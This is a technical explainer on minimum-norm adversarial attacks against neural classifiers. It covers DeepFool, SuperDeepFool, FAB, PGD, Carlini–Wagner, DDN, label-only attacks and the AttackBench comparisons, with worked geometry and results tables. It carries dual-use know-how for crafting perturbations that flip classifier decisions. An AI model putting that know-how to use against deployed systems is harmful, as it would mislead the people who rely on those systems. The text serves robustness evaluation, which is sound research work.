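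Such errors can distort comparisons between networks. In one test, the group trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch of an image. DeepFool measured a rise in the median distance to the boundary from 0.40 without pooling to 0.90 with it, while the corrected method measured a rise from 0.16 to 0.21. Pooling therefore appeared to more than double the network's robustness under DeepFool, but most of the apparent gain came from DeepFool's larger error on the pooled network.

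### SuperDeepFool

The correction is to alternate the two operations from the ellipse. SuperDeepFool, or SDF, takes DeepFool steps to reach the boundary and then re-projects from the original input to improve the direction. The variant SDF(m, n) takes m DeepFool steps followed by n re-projections, and repeats this until a re-projected point has a different label from x₀. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues recommend SDF(∞, 1):

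1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the label changes. Call the result x.
2. Compute g at x, the gradient of the new class's score minus that of the original class's score.
3. Move to x₀ + ((x − x₀)·g / |g|²) g.
4. If this point has the original label, go back to 1 and continue from it.
5. Otherwise stop, and shorten the move with a line search.

With many classes, DeepFool thus selects which rival class's boundary to target, and the re-projection uses the same one. In the ellipse example, the method stops after one round because the re-projected point is still past the boundary. On image classifiers, it took up to five or six rounds.

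Each re-projection multiplies the length of the move by the cosine of its angle to g, so it can never lengthen the move. If the angle is large, the move becomes much shorter and may end well inside the original class. The group proves that repeating only this operation, without DeepFool steps, either turns the move parallel to the gradient or shrinks it to zero, which returns the search to its starting point.

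This may be why several re-projections in a row don't help. The lengths and gradient counts in the table below come from a small convolutional network and the cosines from three other networks, all trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Median ℓ2 length | Gradients per image | Cosine, LeNet | Cosine, ResNet-18 | Cosine, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
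| SDF(1, 1) | 0.13 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.14 | 26 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.11 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.10 | 32 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A single re-projection after each DeepFool step gives most of the improvement in direction. Running DeepFool all the way to the boundary before re-projecting, as SDF(∞, 1) does, shortens the perturbation further. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that extra re-projections undo the progress of the DeepFool steps, while SDF(∞, 1) always reaches a point with a different label before it corrects the direction. The table is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

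The recommended variant needs a little over twice as many gradients as DeepFool on this small network. On larger networks, the ratio is lower and the perturbations shrink more. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the median perturbation length fell from 0.31 to 0.09, with 37 gradients instead of 23. For a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples, it fell from 1.36 to 0.80. The largest reduction, from 5.31 to 1.37, was on a digit classifier trained to be provably robust. DeepFool also failed to change the label of about 7% of the images on that classifier.

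These results show that DeepFool's distances were far too long, since shorter perturbations also flip the decision, but not that the new distances are minimal. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, which is far from parallel. Pixel limits and corners in the boundary could explain part of the gap, but the perturbations could probably still be shorter.

The same correction works in other norms if the re-projection is adapted to the norm. For ℓ∞, every pixel changes by the same amount, (x − x₀)·g / ‖g‖₁, in the direction of the sign of its gradient. On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, this cut DeepFool's median ℓ∞ perturbation from 0.031 to 0.019 and from 0.043 to 0.027. A targeted version uses the DeepFool run and the gradient for a chosen class. It succeeded on 98.2% of images, and the group does not know why it failed on the others.

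### FAB: staying close to the original at every step

SuperDeepFool returns to the original input after reaching the boundary. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, uses the original input in every step. FAB also handles the allowed range of pixel values exactly.

The allowed input range matters even for a flat boundary. Take the earlier function f = 3a + 4b − 10 at the origin, where the projection step is (1.2, 1.6), and suppose b may not exceed 1. A DeepFool implementation that clips after each step moves to (1.2, 1), where f is still −2.4. Because of clipping, each later step leaves 64% of the remaining gap, so the method approaches the boundary but never reaches it.

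FAB solves the bounded problem in one step. The solution can be found by moving from the origin along the gradient until b reaches its limit at (0.75, 1). From there b stays at 1 and a alone rises until f is zero at (2, 1), the nearest legal point on the line, at a distance of 2.24. With many features, the method sorts them by when they reach their limits and finds the two limits between which f reaches zero. Because of the sorting, the time this takes grows roughly as d log d for d features, which is small compared with the time for a pass through a large network. A feature that may not change has equal upper and lower bounds. If no legal point lies on the flat boundary, FAB goes to the corner of the legal range closest to that boundary.

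In each iteration, FAB linearizes the margin at the current point x and picks the nearest rival class, as DeepFool does. It then computes two bounded projections onto the same flat boundary, a move δ from x and a move δ₀ from the original x₀. The next point is a weighted average of the two results:

(1 − α)(x + ηδ) + α(x₀ + ηδ₀)

The factor η, usually 1.05, moves the point slightly past the linearized boundary, and a final clip keeps it within the valid input range. The weight α is the length of δ divided by the combined length of δ and δ₀, capped at 0.1 in the experiments on small images. When x is close to the boundary, α is small and the next point stays near x. The weight is chosen this way because the linearization is computed at x and is most reliable there, while x₀ may be too far away for it to hold.

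When FAB reaches a point with a different label, it records the point if it is the closest to x₀ so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards x₀ and continues from there, which lets it follow the boundary towards closer and closer crossings.

On the ellipse, the first FAB iteration is DeepFool's step lengthened by 5%, because x and x₀ are still the same point. The backward step leads to (1.189, 0.878). Projecting x₀ onto the boundary linearized there gives (1.113, 0.833), within 0.003 of the true nearest crossing. But FAB gives this projection a weight of 0.1, so the next point is (1.162, 0.815), 0.354 from x₀. SuperDeepFool gives the projection from x₀ full weight. FAB's smaller weight only slows the search on a smooth ellipse, but on a network whose gradients change quickly, a full jump may land where the linearization is no longer accurate.

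After its last iteration, FAB tries three times to shorten the best move it has found. Each time, it estimates where f is zero on the segment by interpolating between the margin at x₀, which is negative, and the margin at the end point, which is positive. (The printed formula adds the two margins in its denominator where it should subtract them.) On the segment from x₀ to DeepFool's point on the ellipse, the three estimates are 0.334, 0.352 and 0.3526, all short of the boundary at 0.3527. None of them changes the decision, so the search would return the original 0.447. Halving the interval instead, or adding a tiny overshoot at the end, avoids this.

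FAB can also restart from random points around x₀, at half the distance of the best crossing so far. Only these restarts search for a closer crossing in an entirely different direction, because the other steps refine a crossing within the same part of the boundary.

Croce and Hein tested which additions matter by removing some of them and attacking a digit classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. They compared robust accuracy, the share of images the network still classified correctly under attack, at a range of perturbation sizes. Mixing in the projection from x₀ improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step, mixing again improved the results for the same number of restarts. Using a hundred restarts improved them further. These results support each addition separately, but they come from a single network and a single norm.

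DeepFool left an average ℓ2 robust accuracy of 56.1% across six classifiers of digits or CIFAR-10 images and five perturbation sizes. FAB lowered this to 36.4% with 10 restarts and 35.6% with 100. For ℓ∞, the average was 58.8% with DeepFool, 46.2% with 10 restarts of FAB and 45.5% with 100. Ten restarts were therefore enough for most of FAB's improvement over DeepFool.

The number of iterations per run seems more important. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes three checks on whether a point found by FAB is locally the closest on the boundary. With 100 iterations, about 85% of correctly classified inputs led to a high-quality point, though the paper also gives a figure of over 90%. With 20 iterations, the points still passed the first two checks, but hardly any passed the third. FAB computes the gradients of all classes in every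 iteration, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. Croce and Hein offer a version that needs less computation. It targets one fixed class, normally the one with the second-highest score, and counts any change of label as a success.

### What the convergence theorems promise

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' convergence result for DeepFool requires much the same conditions as Polyak and Tremba's theorem. Within a ball around the input that contains a boundary point, the length of the gradient must stay above some ζ, and the gradient may change by at most β per unit of distance. The ball's radius ε must also be small enough, but the paper misstates this condition as ε < (ζ/β)², which compares a length with the square of a length and so could hold in one unit of measurement and fail in another. The proof uses a different condition.

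The argument can be repaired by bounding the linearization error, which is at most βs²/2 after a step of length s. DeepFool's next step has to close a gap of at most that size, so its length is at most βs²/(2ζ). If the first step is shorter than 2ζ/β and the points stay within the ball, the steps shrink faster and faster, and the points converge to one on the boundary.

DeepFool can converge to a boundary point that is not the nearest one. If it kept projecting on the ellipse after the sign changed, it would converge to (1.170, 0.811), which is exactly on the boundary at a distance of 0.3545. That is 1.4% farther than the nearest crossing and slightly farther than the point we get by shortening the first step. SuperDeepFool gives separate local results for the DeepFool step and for the re-projection, but none for alternating the two.

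*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on the error. Its method computes the gradient only once, at x₀, and searches along the straight line in that direction for the first point where f is zero. Because the line can cross the boundary several times, they adapt bisection to look for the first crossing. With many classes, they either search along one line per rival class and keep the shortest result, or save time with a single search on the margin against whichever rival scores highest.

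Let t be the distance along the line and d the true distance. If x₀ is within some distance σ of the boundary, then

d ≤ t ≤ ρd

where ρ is a number between √2 and 2. Brau and colleagues suggest ρ ≈ 1.46. For that value, σ is at least 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives. That norm measures how fast the gradient can change. On a flat boundary the second derivatives are zero and σ is infinite, as it should be.

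On the ellipse, searching along the first gradient gives the distance of 0.353 in the table, less than 1% more than the shortest distance, 0.350. The theorem does not cover x₀, because x₀ is too far from the boundary. The largest second derivative is 8 and the gradient on the ellipse can be as short as 4, so the guaranteed σ is below 0.07.

If x₀ is close enough to the boundary, the theorem also gives a lower bound of t/ρ on the length of any perturbation that changes the decision. Brau and colleagues tested this bound with strong attacks, which found no shorter perturbation. But computing σ properly would require knowing every point where the gradient vanishes, so they estimate σ from experiments. The lower bound is only as reliable as that estimate, unlike the certified radius of Weng and colleagues, which follows from the network's weights. The theorem also assumes that second derivatives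 exist, but a ReLU network has none at its corners.

### How curved the boundaries are

All these corrections would be unnecessary if decision boundaries were flat, and would fail if boundaries were so irregular that a gradient gave no information about the nearest crossing. The evidence indicates that networks' boundaries lie between these extremes, but the findings differ considerably from one network to another.

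In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), the straight line along the first gradient met the boundary at 1.06 times the distance of the closest crossing, on average, though for 7% of the inputs it left the legal range of images before reaching the boundary. One gradient and a line search were therefore nearly enough in that study. On the Wide ResNet, DeepFool's perturbations were almost twice as long as SuperDeepFool's, even after a line search had shortened both. The boundaries of the larger network are probably harder to follow, although the two results aren't strictly comparable because DeepFool can bend away from the first gradient.

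Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature by dividing the norm of the second derivatives by the length of the gradient, which gives roughly the fastest rate at which the gradient can turn, in radians per unit of distance. This averaged 74 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and 1.7 for a robust one trained on SuperDeepFool's perturbations. At these rates, the gradient can turn by one radian (57 degrees) within a distance of about 0.014 on the ordinary network and 0.6 on the robust one. The nearest crossings found were around 0.1 away for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and typically 1.0 away for the robust network. A linearization is therefore more accurate over the distance to the crossing on the robust network.

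We can also use these figures to estimate where the bound of Brau and colleagues applies. With a curvature of 74, σ would be about 0.002, or a fiftieth of the distance from a typical image to the boundary. This estimate is crude because the theorem uses the worst values near the boundary rather than an average.

DeepFool's error does not always increase with a network's average curvature. It did for the two ResNet-50s, where DeepFool's distance was 3.4 times SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary network and 1.7 times on the adversarially trained one, which had lower curvature. In the pooling experiment, however, the ResNet-18 with max-pooling had lower curvature than the one without (15 against 23), but DeepFool's distance was 4.3 times SuperDeepFool's with max-pooling and only 2.5 times without. An average over all inputs may miss details that affect an individual search, such as a few places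 where the gradient almost vanishes or changes abruptly.

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary. For CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest crossing, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. At 50 boundary points they computed the principal curvatures, which describe how strongly the boundary bends in each of several perpendicular directions. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures, so the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, like a saddle.

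The boundary bent more sharply in the directions that contain close crossings than in random directions, and it was more curved next to adversarial examples than between pairs of test images. The first result matters for SuperDeepFool, because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues justify its flat approximation by the small mean curvature that earlier studies had found near images. A mean over thousands of directions can be close to zero even if the boundary bends sharply in the few directions an attack uses, and positive and negative values also cancel.

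Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the images, and it had a much larger effect than the network's architecture or accuracy. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one perpendicular direction to the next, so many quite different changes to an image are almost as short as the shortest one found. A method can therefore get the distance nearly right and still return a perturbation very different from the nearest one.

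A second geometric study from 2026, *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko), is less informative on this point. It estimates how much boundary a network has in a given region, the high-dimensional equivalent of surface area, and finds that convolutional networks with less boundary classify images more accurately. Area is related to curvature, since a crumpled boundary has more area than a flat one across the same region, but the study leaves measuring curvature to future work.

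## How boundary projection compares with other attacks

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. A fixed-budget attack tests whether any change of a given size ε or less can flip it, by searching those changes for the one that causes the network's worst mistake. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, so one run shows how many images survive at every ε, while a fixed-budget attack has to run again for each ε.

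### Fixed-budget attacks

The fast gradient sign method takes one step:

x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss equals ln(1 + e^f), where f is the rival's score minus the correct class's score. Its gradient is ∇f times the probability of the rival class, so the sign method's step has the same direction as DeepFool's ℓ∞ step and differs only in length. DeepFool calculates the length from the gap and the slopes, as |f| / ‖∇f‖₁, whereas the user of the sign method picks the length ε in advance.

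For the linear function f = 3a + 4b − 10, the boundary is 1.43 away from the origin in the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 1, the sign method moves to (1, 1), where f is −3, and fails. With ε = 1.5, it reaches (1.5, 1.5), where f is 0.5, and succeeds. Both results correctly show whether the boundary is within ε, because the boundary is flat. When the boundary is curved, the gradient at x may not predict how f changes across the rest of the allowed range, and the method uses only that gradient.

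Projected gradient descent (PGD) does compute new gradients. It repeats a shorter step of length α and pulls the point back into the allowed range each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = P(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ)))

P resets any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value, or outside the legal pixel range, to the nearest limit. The user chooses α and ε. PGD can keep changing the input after it crosses the boundary, since a more confident mistake has a higher loss.

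Auto-PGD (APGD), a later version of PGD by Croce and Hein, halves its step length when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB and Square, a gradient-free attack. It is the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard of robust models.

Any fixed-budget attack can also estimate a distance if run at several values of ε. Cinà and colleagues run each such attack ten times per image, doubling or halving ε until they have one failure and one success, then bisecting between those two values.

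### Penalties and changing radii

The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 turns the requirement to flip the decision into a penalty. It minimises

|r|² + c · max(−f(x + r), 0)

The second term, the penalty, is positive until the point crosses the boundary and zero afterwards. Before the crossing, each step moves r along c∇f − 2r, so the penalty pushes the point towards the boundary while the first term pulls it back towards x. They balance where r = (c/2)∇f, which makes r parallel to the gradient, as the shortest change must be.

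For f = 3a + 4b − 10, they balance at (1.5c, 2c), which is short of the boundary if c is below 0.8. For larger c, the minimum is at DeepFool's answer, (1.2, 1.6), but the optimiser tends to oscillate across the boundary there. The right c differs from image to image, so the attack repeats the search with several values. Most implementations allow 10,000 steps by default.

ALMA, an attack based on augmented Lagrangians, instead adjusts the penalty weight during a single run. The primal-dual attacks PDGD and PDPGD also update the weight and the change r together.

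DDN (decoupled direction and norm) has no penalty. It steps along the gradient, ignoring its length, and then rescales the whole change r to the current radius. The radius shrinks by a few percent if the last point had a different label and grows otherwise. Fast minimum-norm (FMN) extends this idea to other norms. It shrinks the radius towards the length of the best change found so far and adjusts it less as the run goes on.

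In the flat example, the boundary is 2 units away in the ℓ2 norm. If DDN starts with a radius of 1 and changes it by 5% at a time, it needs 15 increases to cross the boundary, and then the radius stays within about 4% of the boundary distance. DeepFool reaches the boundary in one step. DDN is slower because it doesn't use the length of the gradient, which is an advantage when that length is misleading.

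| Attack | Step | What sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | Along ∇f | Gap divided by gradient length |
| Fast gradient sign | Along the signs of ∇L, once | ε, chosen by the user |
| PGD | Along the signs of ∇L, then back into range | α and ε, chosen by the user |
| Carlini–Wagner | Along c∇f − 2r | The optimiser's learning rate and c |
| DDN, FMN | Along the rescaled gradient, then onto a ball around x | A radius that shrinks after success and grows after failure |

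Scionis and colleagues combined the two approaches by adapting APGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGDmin. Its first radius is the boundary-projection distance, which is the gap divided by the dual norm of the gradient. Later radii follow FMN's rule.

### Walking along the boundary

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that starts on the other side of the boundary, from an image that the network already puts in a different class, such as the closest one in the dataset. The attack bisects between that image and the original to find a boundary point, then moves along the boundary towards the original.

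At each step, the attack linearizes f at the current point and searches the resulting flat boundary for the point closest to the original. (The printed condition for landing on the boundary has the wrong sign.) The new point must have legal pixel values and lie within a trust region around the current point. Without these two limits, the ℓ2 version of this step is the re-projection that SuperDeepFool uses.

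On the ellipse f = a² + 4b² − 4, with the original at (1, 0.5), suppose the walk starts from (2, 1). Bisection finds the boundary at (1.414, 0.707), 0.463 from the original. If the trust region is large enough not to limit the steps, the first step cuts this distance to 0.370 and the second cuts it to 0.350, which matches the true minimum to three decimals.

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with others on six networks, five of them defended, and tuned each attack's settings. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, their attack's median ℓ2 change was 1.15, against 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the three were almost equal, at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75. In the ℓ∞ norm, their attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 37%, while PGD reduced it to 51% with changes of the same size. The ℓ2 version was close to its final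 result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. They did not run DeepFool, which they considered much weaker than PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

"Boundary Projection" is also the name of a specific attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Walking on the Edge*. The attack reaches the boundary quickly, then uses its remaining iterations to shrink the change while staying near the boundary. The comparisons below don't include it.

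### When only the label is visible

An attacker who sees only labels can find a boundary point by bisection but cannot compute the gradient there. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, estimates the gradient's direction by taking many small random steps from the boundary point and querying the label after each. It then averages the steps, reversing the ones that don't reach the new class. The parts of the steps along the boundary tend to cancel out, while the parts perpendicular to it add up.

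For a flat boundary we can work out how accurate this is. With d features and B queries, the cosine between the estimate and the true perpendicular direction is about

1 / √(1 + πd / 2B)

For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a gradient direction estimated from a thousand queries has a cosine of about 0.41 with the true direction, and one estimated from ten thousand has a cosine of about 0.82. Someone with access to the network gets the exact direction from one backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient.

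In tabular data, small random steps may not be possible, because features such as job category have no intermediate values. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, therefore don't use the perpendicular direction. They rank features by their influence on the decision and change them until the label flips. After bisecting to the boundary, they move one feature at a time back towards its original value, as long as the label stays flipped. They report success rates above 90% with few queries. But the method only guarantees a local minimum, and a success rate doesn't measure how close the changes are to the smallest possible ones.

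### Cost and accuracy on ImageNet

SuperDeepFool's developers compared it with six other minimum-norm attacks in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the median ℓ2 change and the average number of gradients computed per image for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for one trained on adversarial examples.

| Attack | Ordinary: median | Gradients | Adversarially trained: median | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
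| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

Every attack flipped at least 98.8% of the images. DeepFool needed the fewest gradient computations but found the largest changes. SuperDeepFool's changes were only slightly smaller than those of FAB, FMN and ALMA, so its main advantage is in computation. It needed about a third to a half as many gradients as ALMA and about a twentieth as many as FAB.

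The attacks differed much more on the provably robust digit classifier, where SuperDeepFool had cut DeepFool's median perturbation length from 5.31 to 1.37. ALMA's median was 1.26, FMN's 1.34 and DDN's 1.46. FAB's was still 3.34 with 10,000 gradients, and Carlini–Wagner flipped fewer than 5% of the images. ALMA's result took 1,000 iterations; with 100, its median was four times as large. FMN flipped 89% of the images with 1,000 iterations and 68% with 100. SuperDeepFool flipped all of them with 52 gradients, and it stops by itself, so the user doesn't have to set an iteration count.

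Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used SuperDeepFool to replace the part of AutoAttack that takes the most computation, a version of APGD that targets chosen classes. On six robust CIFAR-10 networks, the original AutoAttack used 1.3 to 2.9 times as many gradients as the new combination. The new combination was at least as strong on five of the networks, where it lowered the measured accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more, and slightly weaker on the sixth.

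### AttackBench

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, runs attacks with their default settings and at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its score is based on the curve of accuracy against the size of the change. Let ρ₀ be the accuracy on unchanged images and ε₀ the size at which the best result of all attacks combined has flipped every image. If A is the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the combined curve, then

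score = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 100% if it always matches the best known change, and zero if all its changes are longer than ε₀, even if they all flip the decision.

The table gives ℓ2 scores, in percent, for one implementation of each attack on five CIFAR-10 networks. The single gradient step is the ℓ2 version of the fast gradient sign method. For each image, it searches for the smallest ε that flips the decision.

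| Attack | Undefended | Provable defence | Defence against unseen attacks | Adversarial training with extra data | Masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 81.2 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 98.4 | 37.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
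| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
| Single gradient step | 45.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 38.6 |

DDN and APGD tie for first place with an average of 92.9%. On the four networks without masked gradients, FAB averages 94.0%, just behind DDN's 95.3% and ahead of APGD's 92.9%. So a method built on boundary projection can compete with the best attacks if it keeps correcting its direction. DeepFool averages about 50% on the same four networks, but it needs much less computation. On the undefended network, its original code used 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image, while DDN used about 1,000 of each.

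In the ℓ∞ norm, the version of APGD that targets several classes scores highest, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. DeepFool scores 46.8% on CIFAR-10, below the fast gradient sign method's 63%. Without the network that has masked gradients, the gap narrows to about 58% for DeepFool and 66% for the sign method. In this comparison the sign method gets its own ε for each image, and DeepFool no longer has the advantage it had in the 2015 experiments.

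Some AttackBench scores may be unreliable. Brendel and colleagues' boundary walk ranks among the worst attacks, but on the undefended network it made 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, so it apparently never got past searching for a starting point. Its score is therefore weak evidence about the walk itself. One APGD implementation made a single forward pass, flipped no decisions and still scored 66.2%, although the formula should give zero. DeepFool's low scores are more credible, because two separate implementations both score 67.2% on the undefended network and a third scores lower.

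### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if they give little information about where the decision boundary is, even though the boundary may be close. Attacks that rely on gradients then fail or return changes far larger than necessary, so the network looks robust.

Very large scores can cause this, because they make the rival's probability, and with it the cross-entropy gradient, almost vanish. Once the gap between the scores is a little over 100, the probability is too small for a 32-bit number, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the input unchanged. DeepFool on raw scores avoids this problem, because multiplying all scores by 1,000 multiplies both the gap and the gradient by 1,000, and the projection step stays the same.

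Defensive distillation, a 2015 defence, inflated scores in roughly this way. Its developers claimed that 99% of digits withstood changes to up to 112 pixels, but Carlini and Wagner later reduced that share to 3.6%. Such masking doesn't defeat every attack that uses cross-entropy. After Brendel and colleagues tuned PGD, it did nearly as well as the boundary walk on this network.

The masked network in AttackBench keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps whenever the ranking of two units changes. DeepFool and FAB both use the gradient to calculate the distance to the boundary, but here the gradient describes the slope between jumps and is a poor guide to that distance. One DeepFool implementation flipped the network's decision on every image, a success rate of 100%, but its changes were so large that it scored 0.9%.

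APGD, DDN and FMN use only the gradient's direction, which is probably why they do better on the masked network. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't affect the step, and that the top-ranked ones all vary their step length during the run. But ALMA also does poorly on the masked network, so dividing by the gradient's length is not the only weakness that masking exposes.

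Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most reliable close to the boundary, where their attack stays, while Carlini–Wagner can get stuck farther away. Their attack's large lead on the adversarially trained digit classifier fits this argument, though they didn't test it separately. Label-only attacks use no gradients, so gradient masking alone cannot make them fail.

### Combining attacks in 2026

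No attack in AttackBench finds the shortest change for every image. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes) among several attacks. They used seven minimum-norm attacks: APGDmin, FMN, DDN, ALMA, the two primal-dual attacks and σ-zero, which minimises the number of changed pixels. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the average score most per query. The algorithm built the combinations using 17 robust networks, and the researchers tested them on 13 others.

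For the ℓ2 norm and a budget of 12,000 queries, the algorithm gave 6,100 queries to PDGD, 3,000 to ALMA and 2,900 to APGDmin. It gave none to DDN, although DDN was the joint leader on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench. An attack improves a combination by finding smaller changes where the other attacks do badly, and an attack with a good average may not do that.

The next table compares this combination with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks, at the size of change that AutoAttack normally uses.

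| Norm | Networks where the combination was at least as strong | Average accuracy removed beyond AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 5 | −0.2 points |

The largest ℓ2 difference was on an ImageNet network, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. Even with 4,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks in the ℓ2 norm. AutoAttack used 372 to 7,006 queries per image on these networks, with the highest counts on the most robust ones.

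Over the whole curve, the combination also did at least as well as AutoAttack on 13 of the networks in the ℓ1 norm, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison somewhat favours the combination, because AutoAttack doesn't report distances. Scionis and colleagues therefore ran it at ten sizes and drew straight lines between the results, which overstates the network's accuracy wherever the true curve falls below a line. They also warn that their pool would misjudge networks that mask their gradients, because all its attacks depend on gradients.

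The pool included FAB only as a component of AutoAttack, and it didn't include DeepFool or SuperDeepFool. AttackBench didn't test SuperDeepFool either, so the evidence that it needs little computation still comes from its developers. Adding SuperDeepFool to the pool would be simple, because the method for building combinations needs only the distances each attack finds and the queries it uses.

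## Restricting the change to a chosen set of features

The nearest crossing may require changes that nobody can make. A loan applicant can't become younger, and an attacker who puts a sticker on a traffic sign changes only the pixels under the sticker. The features that can change form the allowed set S, and the task is to find the shortest change within S that flips the decision while all other features keep their original values. Researchers also restrict the change to learn how strongly the classifier's decision depends on S. The dependence is strong if a small change within S is enough to flip the decision.

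### The restricted projection

Take a flat margin function f(x) = w·x + c again. A move r reaches the boundary if w·r = −f(x). Now r must be zero outside S, so the slopes of the fixed features multiply zeros and drop out of the equation. Write w_S for w with those slopes set to zero. The equation becomes

w_S·r = −f(x)

From here the derivation is the same as for the ordinary projection. Any part of r at a right angle to w_S would add length without closing the gap, so r must be a multiple of w_S, which gives

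r = −f(x) w_S / |w_S|²

This is the restricted projection, which leaves the fixed features unchanged because w_S is zero there. Its length is |f(x)| / |w_S|, compared with |f(x)| / |w| without the restriction, so the distance grows by the factor |w| / |w_S|. The factor is 1 only if f doesn't depend on any fixed feature.

For f = 3a + 4b − 10 at (0, 0), the unrestricted move is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2. If only a may change, w_S is (3, 0) and the move is (10/9)(3, 0) = (3.33, 0). If only b may change, the move is (0, 2.5). The refused loan applicant has the same gap and, apart from signs, the same slopes, so income would have to rise by about $33,300 with debt fixed, or debt would have to fall by $25,000 with income fixed.

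Computing the unrestricted move and then deleting the changes to forbidden features leaves the point short of the boundary. If only a may change, this gives (1.2, 0), where f is still −6.4. That closes only 36% of the gap, because the deleted change in b would have closed the other 64%. Repeating the procedure moves the point closer to the boundary but never onto it, as with DeepFool's clipped steps.

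The share of the gap that the shortened move still closes is

s = |w_S|² / |w|²

and the restriction lengthens the shortest move by 1/√s. The deleted version points in the right direction in the ℓ2 norm, but its length is too small by a factor of s. Suppose S accounts for 1% of the squared gradient. The correct move is then 10 times as long as the unrestricted one, while deletion closes 1% of the gap.

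Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, state the formula for changes restricted to any subspace, meaning any set of directions that we can combine freely. One such direction might brighten all the pixels of an image together. For any subspace, w_S is the perpendicular projection of w onto it. If the subspace allows changes only to chosen features, this projection sets the other entries of w to zero.

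In other norms, the distance is |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w_S. A restriction can then leave the distance unchanged even if the fixed features affect the classifier's output. For example, the smallest ℓ1 change for the loan applicant involves only debt, so fixing income doesn't affect it.

### A different class may become the nearest

With several classes, the restriction affects the distance to each rival class differently. Suppose two rivals are both 10 points behind the current class, and the gradients of their margins are (3, 4) and (4, 0).

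| Features that may change | Distance to first rival | Distance to second rival |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 2.5 |
| a only | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| b only | 2.5 | unreachable |
| b only, up to a limit of 2 | unreachable | unreachable |

The first rival is nearest if both features are free, and the second is nearest if only a is free. With only b free, no change can reach the second rival, because its margin doesn't depend on b, and the formula divides by zero. If b also cannot exceed 2, the first rival's margin can rise from −10 only to −2, so the decision cannot change.

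DeepFool therefore needs two modifications to work within S. It must set the forbidden entries of every gradient to zero before it compares the rivals, and it must skip rivals whose restricted gradient is zero. If it chose the rival before restricting the step, then in the example where only feature *a* is free, it would move toward the first rival and plan a move a third longer than necessary. The final 2% lengthening needs no modification, because the change in a fixed feature is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 1.02.

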